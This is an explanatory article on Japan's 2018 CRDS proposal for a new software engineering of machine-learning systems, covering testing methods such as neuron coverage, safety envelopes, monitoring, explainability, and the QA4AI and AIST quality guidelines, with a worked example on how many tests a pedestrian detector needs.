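# The 2018 CRDS proposal for software engineering of safe and reliable machine-learning systems

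## What CRDS proposed in 2018 and why

In December 2018 the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), a Japanese public think tank, proposed that Japan build a new branch of software engineering for systems that combine hand-written code with trained machine-learning models. Software engineering is the set of methods people use to specify, build, test and maintain software, and most of those methods grew up around programs whose behaviour somebody wrote down in code. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, run a training procedure over them, and apply the resulting model to new inputs. The proposal is titled *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立* (2018), roughly "Establishing a new generation of software engineering to secure the safety and reliability of AI application systems". Much of it concerns quality assurance, which means showing, before and during use,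 that a system does what people require of it well enough.

CRDS is part of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a research funder under the ministry of education and science. CRDS surveys fields of research and writes strategic proposals, which recommend to policymakers and researchers where Japan should concentrate its effort. The government decides whether to fund these proposals.

The proposal took a little over a year to prepare. A CRDS unit began a preliminary study in September 2017 and held a workshop on 8 December, where five outside speakers from companies and research institutes described the problems they were facing. CRDS's *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換* ("The paradigm shift to machine-learning-based system development") records the talks. In May 2018 CRDS set up a formal team under Toshikazu Fukushima, one of its fellows. By September 2018 it had consulted 32 named experts,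 including four from the space agency JAXA and three from the car-parts maker Denso. They also included people who were already calling for much the same thing, such as Hiroshi Maruyama of the AI company Preferred Networks, and Fuyuki Ishikawa and Shin Nakajima of the National Institute of Informatics (NII).

### From written rules to examples

Fukushima opened the workshop with the example of a small alarm system that warns a manager when something goes wrong. A programmer would usually write the condition for the alarm by hand, such as a temperature reading above 90°C. With machine learning, developers instead collect many samples of normal and abnormal readings, and training finds the boundary between them. The part that sends the message can stay ordinary code. CRDS expected future systems to combine circuits, written programs and learned components, whose behaviour comes from training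 on data.

Maruyama's example was converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A programmer who knows the formula can code it directly. Someone using machine learning could buy one thermometer of each kind, note both readings from time to time, and train a function to imitate the pairs. This is a roundabout way to convert temperatures, but it is useful for tasks where nobody can write the formula. Ishikawa, interviewed in NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), thought the most amazing thing about the technique was that people can build systems for tasks they cannot put into words. However, testers then have no written rule to check the system against.

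### Why the V-model fails

Developers of conventional software often follow the V-model. They work down the left arm of the V from requirements to basic design, detailed design and code, splitting the job into smaller pieces. They then work up the right arm, testing single units, then units joined together, then the whole system. The method assumes that a system's functions divide neatly into layers, and that the quality of the lower layers adds up to the quality of the higher ones.

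A programmer can repair one module of well-made ordinary code and leave the rest alone, but adding a single example to a learned component's training data can affect everything the component does. CRDS calls this property CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a phrase it took from *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (2014), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google. The phrase slightly overstates the effect. In its own glossary, CRDS says that when data or settings change slightly, predictions may shift a little or a great deal. A tester cannot know in advance which will happen, and so cannot assume that last month's test results still hold for a retrained model.

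Machine learning also makes it harder to decide which cases to test. For a simple conventional device, testers can list every case beforehand with its correct result, such as a light coming on when they press button A and a sound playing when they press button B. Large conventional systems have too many cases to list in full, as CRDS admitted, but testers can at least use the program's logic to work out where to look. Data-defined behaviour gives them no such starting point. CRDS gave the example of a self-driving car that has to make sense of its surroundings. It may meet rain or fog, a person may dart out from behind something, or a face may appear out of a manhole. It is unclear how to count the possibilities, or how many a developer must test before calling the car safe.

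The same problem arises when investigating an accident. In a conventional system, investigators can trace a failure through the layers of the design to the faulty part. In deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, the learned patterns are stored in the weights of a large network, which people can hardly interpret.

Others shared CRDS's diagnosis. *Quality assurance for AI/CPS software*, from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), states that machine-learned recognition and decisions make structural testing "quite unreliable". Nakajima came to the problem about two years before the workshop, when he asked several specialists how they debugged their deep learning programs. He was surprised to learn that they did nothing a software engineer would call checking a program for correctness.

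### The two harms

CRDS feared that a slow response would hurt Japan in two ways, the first of which was industrial. Engineers trained to write and test programs would find their skills less useful, and software firms and system integrators (companies that assemble systems for clients) that failed to adapt could lose their competitiveness. Mikiya Tani of the electronics company NEC told the workshop that NEC was already finding it hard to guarantee the accuracy of a system's predictions, which made it awkward to agree with clients on when a job was finished. Engineers told Ishikawa of similar worries that a trial version would work well on trial data, but the real data would then turn out to be different.

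The second harm was social. CRDS's *Toward New-generation Software Engineering to Guarantee Safety and Reliability* (2018, English summary) said that if companies put learned components into everyday systems before anyone knew how to assure them, "the resulting difficulties and accidents could produce unexpected social problems". Manufacturers might face product liability claims or recalls. As evidence, CRDS cited an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a stop sign and a deep learning system mistook it for a speed limit sign. It also cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day in March 2016 after malicious users taught it to repeat abuse, and reports of bias in recruitment and in the recognition of particular races. These cases show that learned components fail in unfamiliar ways, though none is an accident in which a machine injured someone.

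CRDS also had commercial reasons for the proposal. It argued that without quality standards, cheap and shoddy AI products might enter Japan, cause accidents and provoke heavy regulation that would shrink the domestic industry. Japanese firms could make quality their selling point if they had sound standards and methods for meeting them.

### A map of the field, and research to fill it

CRDS asked for two things. One was a systematic account of the new field. For a starting point it took SWEBOK, the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, in which the IEEE Computer Society sets out what software engineers should know. CRDS went through SWEBOK's 15 areas and noted what learned components would add to each. Four of them give the flavour:

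| SWEBOK area | What CRDS thought learned components would add |
|---|---|
| Requirements | How strict a requirement can be under a given learning method; revising requirements, such as the degree of human involvement, to suit the accuracy achieved |
| Testing | Ways to test learned parts; design of test data; coping with CACE |
| Maintenance | Watching for changes in the environment since the first training; retraining; continuous data collection |
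| Configuration management | Keeping track of training data, training history and trained models; reuse of trained models |

The maintenance row perhaps differs most from older software practice. A trained model, like a written rule, stays the same until someone changes it, but the model can become less accurate as the world changes and no longer resembles its training data.

CRDS called the table a rough map. Fukushima had presented it in July 2018 at the first workshop of the Special Interest Group on Machine Learning Systems Engineering (MLSE), which several of the people CRDS consulted had supported or helped to set up. The Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST) had founded the group that April, and more than 500 people, many of them from industry, came to its opening symposium in May. Several participants at the July workshop had a similar idea and proposed a body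 of knowledge like SWEBOK, with the working title MLSEBOK. In 2021, CRDS's survey of the research field, *研究開発の俯瞰報告書*, still listed the extension of SWEBOK as a future task.

The other request was for basic research on four challenges: assuring the quality of machine learning itself, keeping the whole system safe, dealing with the "black box" problem, and combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning to solve problems efficiently. CRDS reached these four by listing technical problems and asking what two approaches could contribute to each: collecting and organising knowledge from practice (Approach A), and looking for theory and principles (Approach B).

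To improve training data, developers following approach A pool their know-how about how much data they need and how it should be distributed. Researchers following approach B look for a theory and a measure of data quality that would minimize unforeseen failures. To handle conditions nobody planned for, practitioners following approach A restrict a component's use to conditions that experience has shown to be manageable, and add recovery routines based on experience. Researchers following approach B try to work out when a case counts as unforeseen and how best to design the recovery.

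CRDS was sure that industry would pursue approach A without prompting, because companies already felt the danger. It wanted public funding for approach B. It argued that small improvements to existing methods would not be enough because machine learning is fundamentally probabilistic, and that only a few academic researchers had taken up the subject. It expected that building the discipline would take about ten years.

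This division of labour is weakest in its confidence about approach A, because companies may well learn from practice and keep what they learn to themselves. According to one comment in CRDS's notes from its interviews and workshop, automated driving was ahead of other fields, but competition was fierce and so much of the work was secret that setting standards was difficult. Another comment was that Google and its peers presumably had some way of handling quality, though one tied to their particular applications. CRDS did ask the government to look into safety standards and third-party evaluation, which would make some of this knowledge public, but it still left most of approach A to industry.

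### Why another name

The field already had other names when CRDS proposed "AI software engineering". Maruyama had coined "machine learning engineering" (*kikai gakushu kogaku*), and Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) used it in a January 2018 announcement of a conference session, in which they wrote that conventional software engineering was almost useless for machine learning. Abroad, Andrej Karpathy of Tesla had popularised "Software 2.0". CRDS said that its own term meant nearly the same as both. It avoided them because their definitions had not settled, and a government think tank that put one of them on its cover would have imposed its own reading on a term others were still defining.

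CRDS acknowledged drawbacks in the name "AI software engineering". "AI" is vaguer than "machine learning", the proposal's main subject, but it made the subject easier to place in national policy and left room for problems from other sources, such as humanlike interfaces that mislead their users. "Software engineering" is too narrow, because safety depends on hardware and on the system as a whole, so CRDS used the term in a broader sense. CRDS's *AIソフトウェア工学* (2023) keeps the name but notes that "machine learning engineering" is in common use in Japan and "Software 2.0" abroad.

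### How new is the problem?

CRDS described the move from rules to examples as a paradigm shift. Some of the people it consulted doubted that the difference was so sharp. One comment was that nobody can completely verify a conventional system either, which is why engineers rely so heavily on design reviews. Another was that hardware has always failed and software has always had bugs, and that people had learned to decide how much of that risk to accept. A third was that ordinary software also involves an element of chance because testing effort is limited.

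Maruyama, who was largely responsible for the idea of a new discipline, took this argument furthest. At the workshop, Maruyama cited figures of about 0.4 defects per 1,000 lines in released software, with similar numbers for safety-critical systems. Maruyama argued that firms following the V-model also ship products that are not fully correct, and vouch for them indirectly by pointing to how carefully they worked. A learned component can be checked more directly, because an independent body can withhold a data set from the developers and measure how well the finished product does on it. In *ものづくりとソフトウェア*, Maruyama (2021) was still listing the uncertainties of ordinary development, starting with whether the stated requirements express what the customer really expects.

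CRDS conceded in a footnote that learned components are not inherently less safe than conventional ones and even have some advantages. The code of a learning algorithm is short, which leaves less room for bugs, and a trained model responds quickly. But engineers did not yet have a mature way of assuring these components. *機械学習工学* (2019), a special issue of a Japanese computing magazine, compared the situation with the software crisis of half a century earlier, when projects overran and poor programs multiplied until engineers developed better methods. It gives that history as grounds for optimism.

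Nakajima gave the best reply to the doubters by separating two sources of uncertainty. In conventional development, the model of the problem is imperfect. Engineers could reduce this uncertainty through further analysis, but they stop because of the cost. In machine learning, the observations are incomplete, because developers see only a sample and not the probability distribution that produced it. More data reduces this uncertainty, but no finite sample removes it. Nakajima offered this distinction tentatively, and noted that control engineers had long built models from experiments when a chemical plant was too complicated to specify.

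Maruyama's own list of the limits of machine learning supports Nakajima here. A trained model works only while the future follows the same distribution as the past, it is nearly useless in regions the training data do not cover, and its training sample may be unrepresentative by chance. The first two limits also apply to the independent test, because held-back data can only show how a component performs under conditions like those in which the data were collected, and a car on a public road will eventually meet other conditions. So machine learning does break with past engineering, but less than "paradigm shift" suggests. Engineers have always had to accept some remaining doubt, but with a learned component they cannot remove it by being more thorough. Several of the experts therefore advised CRDS to design around the component by separating safety-critical functions from convenience functions,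 monitoring incoming data for drift, and preparing another way to do the job when the model is wrong.

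## Deciding how much assurance a system needs and how to provide it

Extra tests, monitors and backup systems cost money, and a shop's recommendation engine needs fewer of them than a car does. CRDS proposed rating each application on three properties: how severe a mistake would be, how much the AI's output determines what happens next, and how hard the environment is to control. Quality assurance matters most for applications that rate high on all three.

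### Rating the application

| Property | Postal sorting | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a mistake | Low: a letter goes to the wrong place | High: people may die |
| AI contribution | High: the machine acts on the address it has read | High if the car drives itself, lower if it only warns a driver |
| Difficulty of controlling the environment | Low: the machine does one task in a fixed setting | High: the weather changes and people run into the road |

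CRDS compared the two applications on severity and environment. The middle row is based on CRDS's definition, under which AI contribution is high if an output takes effect directly and low if a person treats it as advice.

The ratings affect when developers need evidence. Machines that read postal addresses came into use before 2000. Their mistakes did little harm and new mail arrived every day, so operators could judge the machines by their results and improve them during use. A carmaker cannot wait to learn from fatal mistakes, so it needs good evidence before an automated car reaches the road. In its later surveys, CRDS grouped medical diagnosis with automated driving for the same reason.

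Developers can change some of these ratings through design, for example by having a doctor make the final decision or by running a vehicle only on a closed site. Having a doctor decide helps only if the doctor checks the output instead of simply approving it.

CRDS gave no scale for the properties and no rule for combining them. It placed whole industries on a chart of severity against AI contribution, but admitted this was somewhat forced because applications within an industry differ. The scheme ranks a car above a mail sorter, but a carmaker cannot use it to work out how many tests to run.

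### Testing the learned component

The first of the four research challenges was to assure the quality of the learned component itself, beginning with its data. Suppose a data set contains 9,900 photographs of pedestrians taken by day and 100 taken by night. A model that recognises every pedestrian by day and none by night will score 99% on test photographs with the same mix. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not expose the fault.

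Fairness also depends partly on the data. Deleting sex or race from the training records does not remove bias if other entries correlate with them. Developers must also choose between definitions of fairness. If 50 of 100 male job applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a model that picks exactly the qualified people meets the criterion of equalized odds, because it treats equally qualified men and women alike. But it accepts 50% of the men and 30% of the women, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. CRDS warned in 2023 that results depend on the criterion, and that making a model fairer usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

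Testers cannot list every case or look up every correct answer, so CRDS pointed to several techniques for producing more and better test cases. Three of these techniques became standard examples in its later surveys.

Metamorphic testing checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes. If a network reads a handwritten digit as 7, it should still read 7 after a tester tilts the image by five degrees. One image can yield dozens of tests, even if nobody has labelled it. However, the method only detects inconsistency, so a network that reads the 7 as a 1 at every angle will pass. Testers also have to choose relations between input and output that hold, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

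Search-based testing treats the choice of tests as an optimisation problem. A tester might simulate a pedestrian stepping into the road and let a program vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's timing and the thickness of the fog. The program scores each run by how close the car comes to the pedestrian, then slightly alters the nearest misses and runs them again. Simulation lets developers try situations that are very rare on real roads, but it is useful only as far as the simulator resembles those roads. CRDS noted that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had driven 10 million miles on public roads by 2018 and 7 billion miles in simulation.

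Neuron coverage adapts an idea from ordinary software testing, which measures the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. *D-Score* (2023) defines neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold. If one picture activates four neurons out of ten and a second picture activates two others, together they cover 60%. The tester then looks for pictures that activate the remaining four.

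### Does neuron coverage find faults?

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, arguing that each neuron tends to learn different rules, so a test set that activates more neurons checks more of what the network has learned. Line coverage reveals little about a neural network because almost any input runs the same code, whereas neuron coverage varies between inputs. The 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Aiming for higher coverage also made the generated test inputs more varied.

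However, more varied inputs don't necessarily reveal more faults. According to *D-Score*, extensive evaluation has shown that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. One plausible reason is that a test generator can raise coverage by distorting pictures until unusual neurons respond, and a carmaker can learn little about real roads from such pictures.

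Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined an earlier comparison of two ways to generate tests. Coverage-driven methods alter inputs to activate new neurons. Gradient-based methods calculate which small changes to an input will most increase the network's error. They confirmed that the coverage-driven methods were less effective. But they also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had uncovered, even when they limited the coverage-driven methods to the differentiable changes that gradient-based methods rely on. Coverage-driven testing may therefore still be a useful supplement.

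*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes many attempts by other researchers to improve the measure itself. One of them, TensorFuzz, groups similar patterns of neuron outputs into clusters and counts how many the tests reach. Another, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on the outputs across a whole layer of the network, and its inventors reported strong results in 2023.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that NLC breaks basic rules for a coverage measure. Adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. They also questioned the experiments that had supported NLC, because these relied on a doubtful ranking of which test sets were better.

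The amount of computation becomes a problem for larger models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much computation coverage criteria need before choosing which to evaluate. For one criterion it leaves out, the work grows roughly with the square of the number of tests multiplied by the square of the number of neurons. With 1,000 tests and a million neurons, that is about a billion billion steps.

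A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence that a component is safe, though testers can still use coverage to vary their inputs. CRDS wrote in 2023, and repeated in February 2026, that nobody had yet properly established whether the new testing techniques were useful enough in real development to justify their cost. Formal verification instead provides a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined region, but in 2023 it worked for neural networks only in limited cases.

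### Repairing one fault without causing another

CACE makes a fault hard to repair once a test has exposed it. Developers may expand the training data with pictures of pedestrians that a network mistook for other objects, retrain the network, and find that it now fails on things it used to recognise.

Engineerable AI, a research project led by Ishikawa, looked for repairs with fewer side effects. In March 2023, NII, Kyushu University and JST announced its results on image recognition for automated driving. The method developed at NII treats each type of mistake separately, such as taking a pedestrian for a motorcyclist or a train for a bus. It narrows down which of the network's parameters, the millions of numbers set by training, contribute to the mistake, then searches for changes to those parameters that would correct it. Finally, it combines the repairs for the different mistakes, taking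 into account how dangerous each mistake is.

The researchers tested the method on a prototype safety benchmark they had drawn up with engineers from car companies and other practitioners. The benchmark sorted 12 types of mistake into three levels of risk and combined them into an overall risk score. NII and its partners reported that the method could repair several types of mistake together, which had been difficult before. Their announcement supports the claim that targeted repair is possible, but it does not show how much safer the network became because it omits the risk scores before and after the repair.

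NII also worked with Fujitsu on a method that uses the history of earlier parameter changes to avoid making the network worse at recognizing important objects. Researchers at Kyushu University changed the network's structure as well as its parameters. These methods reduce the side effects of a repair but do not rule them out, so developers still need to rerun their old tests afterwards.

### Making the whole system safe

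The second challenge was to make a system safe even though nobody can fully guarantee its learned component. One method is the safety envelope, in which engineers use conventional analysis to work out which actions are safe and restrict the learned component to those.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The rear car travels 10 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 40 metres while braking at 5 m/s², so it has to stay at least 25 metres behind. The learned component can choose any larger gap to suit the traffic, and conventional software overrides it if it chooses a smaller one.

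The guarantee depends on these figures being right. If worn brakes slow the rear car at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop, and the safe gap grows to 35 metres.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) extends this approach to other driving rules, such as respecting right of way, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is blocked. Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a car following the rules will not cause an accident, although another driver may still crash into it. CRDS also described safe reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error to earn rewards while respecting safety limits. Some versions penalise unsafe actions, which makes them less likely but does not guarantee that the component will avoid them.

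A safety envelope also relies on the system correctly detecting what is around it. Automated cars use machine learning to recognise people, signs and lanes, and if a learned component misses a pedestrian, the conventional software cannot keep a safe distance from that person. The envelope therefore protects well against bad decisions but much less against bad perception.

Monitoring can catch some of these failures. A monitor checks whether the inputs look unusual and whether the outputs are physically possible. If either check fails, the system switches to a response that engineers prepared in advance. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded work on this approach for self-driving cars and drones in its Assured Autonomy programme. By 2026, CRDS was using "safety envelope" more broadly, to include such monitoring and intervention. The approach works only if a failure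 looks different from normal operation and the monitor detects it in time. A monitor may miss the altered stop sign in CRDS's earlier example, just as people may hardly notice the change.

Monitoring also has to continue for as long as the system is in use. CRDS distinguished between data drift and concept drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when a pandemic alters what people buy. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when a word that used to be a compliment becomes an insult. Developers can respond to both by retraining the model and testing it again before use. A system that keeps learning during use changes without a pause for testing, and CRDS considered its quality far harder to assure. CRDS's notes from its interviews and workshop include a comment that no client would allow a system to change its behaviour in this way after Microsoft's experience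 with Tay.

A fallback takes over when the monitor detects a problem. The system might stop, use a simpler method or hand control to a person. This works only if a safe alternative exists and there is time to reach it. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air the way a car can often pull over, and a driver who has been reading for an hour may need too long to understand what is happening.

Redundancy means having more than one way to do the same job. If two components each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million cases. But if they were trained on the same images and fail in the same conditions, the second component may add almost nothing, so it needs to work in a different way from the first.

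Engineers also need to find dangers that arise when every part works as designed. For this, CRDS recommended STAMP/STPA, a safety analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers use it to look for harmful interactions between the parts of a system, including the learned component. For instance, the component may correctly recognise a pedestrian but send the result too late for the brakes to prevent a collision. Japan's space agency and carmakers were also studying systems that take the less risky action when the component's confidence estimate is low, which requires that estimate to be reliable.

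These methods are harder to apply to AI agents, which break a task into steps and carry them out on their own. Engineers can calculate a safe distance between cars, but it is less clear how to define every safe action for an agent that can send messages, change files and make payments. CRDS wrote in 2026 that researchers still needed to develop tests and safety envelopes for such agents.

### Explaining what the component did

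The third challenge was the black box problem. Explanations could help designers and users predict what a system will do, as well as helping people investigate accidents. CRDS took three approaches from a DARPA programme on explainable AI that ran from 2017 to 2021:

- **Deep explanation** analyses the inside of a neural network. It can produce a heat map showing which parts of a picture most influenced the result.
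- **Interpretable models** use methods that people can follow, such as decision trees, and researchers try to make them more accurate. NEC had sold a system of this kind since 2012.
- **Model induction** leaves the black box as it is and builds a simpler model that imitates its behaviour.

DARPA mainly wanted to help soldiers understand and manage AI systems. CRDS noticed that DARPA did not mention quality assurance in its programme. DARPA seemed to assume that people who knew the reasons for a decision could judge for themselves whether the system was working properly.

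That assumption is doubtful because many explanations are only approximations. For example, a bank's model might refuse loans to people from certain neighbourhoods where incomes are low. A simple model based on income could reproduce most of those decisions, and the bank could present it as a harmless explanation. CRDS warned in 2023 that people could construct such deceptive explanations. A heat map can also mislead unintentionally, because it shows where the important parts of a picture are but not how the network used them.

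Explanations can be easy to understand without being accurate. CRDS discussed this problem in 2026 using four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These say that a system should give reasons for its results, that people should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should accurately reflect how the system reached its results, and that the system should operate only within its limits. Popular tools such as LIME and SHAP make a black box easier to understand, but the accuracy of their explanations is limited because they approximate the system from outside. A small decision tree can be explained more clearly and accurately, but larger trees are hard to follow.

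Large language models can also produce written explanations of their answers, but a convincing explanation does not prove that the model reached its answer that way. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to test next. If a heat map suggests that a network recognises trains by the rails beneath them, a tester can remove the rails from the pictures and see whether the answer changes.

### Combining learning with reasoning

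The fourth challenge was to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. CRDS gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which searches possible moves and uses deep learning to decide which ones to explore first. In a Japanese project on automated driving, a learned component identified the situation and a knowledge-based component predicted what dangers might follow.

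CRDS acknowledged that this challenge overlapped with those on safety and explanation, but thought that combining the two methods could also solve problems more efficiently. It developed the idea in a separate proposal on "fourth-generation AI" in March 2020. People can inspect explicit rules more easily than the weights of a network, but the rules still depend on what the learned component has recognised. For example, a system with a rule that a child may follow a ball into the road will not slow down if it fails to detect the ball.

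## Managing quality through a project with the two Japanese guidelines

Two groups in Japan had begun turning these problems into working procedures before CRDS published its proposal in December 2018. One was the Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial-Intelligence-based products and services (QA4AI), which 27 people and organisations founded in April 2018. It published its guideline in May 2019. The other was AIST, which was already working with NII and private companies to define levels of quality and develop testing tools. Oiwa (2018) presented AIST's plans in December 2018 in *CPS & AI 時代のソフトウェアセキュリティ・セーフティ* ("Software security and safety in the age of cyber-physical systems and AI"), and expected a draft guideline within the next year. AIST published its guideline in June 2020.

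The proposal did not start either effort. CRDS knew about QA4AI, described its working groups, and wanted a coordinating body to bring such activities together. AIST and NII drew up the first edition of the AIST guideline with a committee from companies and universities. Five of the 32 experts CRDS had consulted worked at these institutes: Satoshi Sekiguchi and Yoichi Motomura at AIST, and Ishikawa, Nakajima and Ichiro Hasuo at NII. These affiliations are not evidence that the five helped write the guideline or that the proposal influenced it. The fourth edition's chapter on related documents has headings for the government's AI principles, the economy ministry's contract guideline and the QA4AI guideline, but none for the CRDS proposal. The guideline may still cite the proposal in passing, but the missing heading suggests that AIST did not treat the proposal as one of its foundations.

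Both guidelines came early by international standards. Konishi and colleagues (2022) of AIST wrote in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* ("Towards a system of machine learning quality management") that Japan was ahead of the world in this work. In July 2021, the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published the foreign guideline that CRDS considered similarly detailed.

### QA4AI's five axes

The QA4AI guideline gives developers checklists under five headings, which it calls axes. Take a factory camera that looks for cracks in metal parts. The questions below are illustrations of what each axis covers:

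| Axis | A question about the factory camera |
|---|---|
| Data Integrity | Do the training pictures include every kind of crack that matters, and did the team keep the test pictures separate? |
| Model Robustness | Does the model still find a crack when the lighting changes slightly? |
| System Quality | What happens to a cracked part if the model misses it? |
| Process Agility | How quickly can the team correct the model when the factory changes its metal supplier? |
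| Customer Expectation | Does the factory owner expect the camera to find every crack? |

A team can use the checklists to plan its work at the start of a project and to look for gaps before release. The axes affect one another. If the factory owner expects a perfect camera, the developers must either provide much stronger evidence on the other four axes or explain that no learned component is perfect. A team that looked only at the model's accuracy could miss this problem until the owner refused to accept the finished system.

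Developers can use a checklist to see what to examine, but they still have to decide what counts as a good answer for their product. QA4AI therefore added chapters for particular fields. Its first working groups covered automated driving, factories, smart speakers and creative work such as generating 3D video. The guideline later had chapters on generative systems, voice interfaces, industrial processes, automated driving and reading printed or handwritten text. In 2024 QA4AI added a sixth field, large language models and conversational AI.

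CRDS describes the QA4AI and AIST guidelines as complementary, with many points in common. QA4AI's fields help a team find the questions that matter for its kind of product. The AIST guideline focuses more on turning requirements for the whole product into requirements for the data and the model.

### AIST's route from the product to the data

AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第4版* (2023), the fourth edition of the guideline, distinguishes three kinds of quality. Quality in use is what the finished product should achieve for its users. External quality is what the rest of the system needs from the learned component. Internal quality consists of the component's own properties, which developers can measure or assess through how they build it.

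In AIST's example of an automated car, quality in use includes not hitting obstacles in conditions where the car is able to drive. For that, the object-recognition component has to work correctly in all the expected weather conditions and at all the expected times of day, which is an external quality. One internal quality that supports it is the coverage of the training data. For a share-trading service, the quality in use might be the largest possible profit, the external quality a small error in price forecasts, and the internal quality the model's accuracy. Because these aims differ so much, AIST leaves each project to define its own quality in use.

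A project following the guideline goes through these steps:

1. The team settles the system's purpose, works out what could go wrong, and checks which safety standards already apply.
2. It identifies the quality in use.
3. It sketches the system and decides which job the learned component will do.
4. It sets the level of each external quality that the component must reach.
5. It chooses ways to check each internal quality and carries out those checks during development.
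6. It continues checking after the system goes into use.

The fourth edition lists five external qualities: risk avoidance, AI performance, fairness, privacy and AI security. Fairness matters greatly when a bank decides on loans, and a pedestrian detector needs a high level of risk avoidance. The other four qualities depend on security, because an attacker who can manipulate the component can undermine any of them.

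The required level can change during a project. If a person watches the system during a trial and can step in, a mistake is less likely to cause harm, so a lower level may be enough. AIST advises developers to change the quality target at the same time as the supervision. Otherwise, a carmaker could remove the safety driver while still relying on evidence gathered for a supervised car.

Developers then meet the external requirements by working on 14 internal qualities in five groups. The questions in the last column are again illustrations:

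| Group | Internal qualities | A question about a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prior analysis of the problem's structure; analysis of the problem domain; data design | Which weathers and roads will the car meet? |
| B | Coverage of the data; uniformity of the data; validity of the data; validity of the data for each external quality | Are there enough pictures of foggy nights? |
| C | Correctness of the model; stability of the model; validity of the model for each external quality | Does a little blur make it miss someone? |
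| D | Reliability of the program; other aspects of the program's reliability | Does the code around the model contain bugs? |
| E | Monitoring and recording during use; maintaining quality during use | Did the latest retraining make anything worse? |

AIST sets requirements by level for nine of the 14, including coverage and correctness. A team with a demanding external target therefore has to do more for these nine than a team whose product can do little harm.

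Group A comes first because AIST wants developers to analyse rare and dangerous conditions before they collect most of their data. Programmers have to analyse the conditions a system will face before they can write rules for them, but developers using machine learning can skip that work, so they may overlook such a condition.

AIST treats good data as a means to a good component. It prefers numerical checks where they work, but these can miss some problems. For example, a model may still score well on ordinary tests when someone has deliberately added false examples to the data set, so the team also needs to know where the data came from.

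The guideline supplements older safety standards. Where a failure could cause serious physical harm, AIST tells developers to first apply IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, or an equivalent. They then use the guideline where conventional software methods do not suit a learned component. The guideline mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers supply examples with correct answers. It excludes problems where developers cannot provide the right answer, such as training a program to play a game better than they can.

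The procedure also helps with contracts. Oiwa complained in 2018 that a developer could not distinguish a defect from a customer's request for something new, and might have to maintain a system indefinitely. Buyers could not tell carefully made AI from a cheap and careless version. Under the guideline, a client can write quality requirements into the contract, and a developer can use them to estimate the work and the price. AIST (2024) recommends reaching a separate agreement at each stage, from the first requirements through trials to maintenance, and returning to an earlier stage if necessary.

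### A worked example: 24 driving conditions

Suppose a carmaker wants its detector to recognise pedestrians in three weathers (clear, rain and fog), at two times of day (day and night), and on four types of road (motorways, city streets, residential streets and country roads). This example does not come from either guideline. It gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations, or cells. Listing the weathers and roads is part of analysing the problem domain. Deciding which combinations the data must include is data design, and checking that each cell contains enough pictures concerns coverage.

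Suppose the detector misses a proportion *p* of pedestrians in one cell. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, this chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no misses in 3,000 representative tests can say with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate in that cell is below about 0.1%. Testing all 24 cells to this standard takes 24 × 3,000 = 72,000 cases.

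If the carmaker spread 3,000 tests evenly, each cell would have only 125, and passing all of them would show only that the failure rate in that cell was below about 2.4%. A detector that missed 2% of pedestrians on foggy country roads at night would pass all 125 tests in that cell about 8% of the time.

The 72,000 clean tests give 95% confidence in each cell's result separately, but less in all 24 results together. If the true failure rate were just above 0.1% in every cell, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one cell passed. To have 95% confidence in all 24 at once, the carmaker would need nearly 6,200 clean tests per cell, or about 148,000 in total.

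The tests also have to be independent. A camera can record 100 pictures of the same person crossing a road, so 3,000 pictures may show only 30 people. If the detector tends to recognise a given person in all of their pictures or in none, the carmaker has something closer to 30 tests than 3,000. Passing all 30 would only put the failure rate below about 10%.

If one test fails and the developers retrain the detector, then because of CACE they have to test the new version in all 24 cells again, with new pictures if they used the old ones for retraining.

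A failure rate of 0.1% would also be far too high for a car that relied on this detector alone. If 10,000 cars each met ten pedestrians a day, they could miss up to 100 people daily. To show a rate below one in a million, the carmaker would need about three million tests without a failure in each cell, or 72 million in total. Developers therefore also need the monitors, backups and other system-level protections that CRDS wanted researchers to study.

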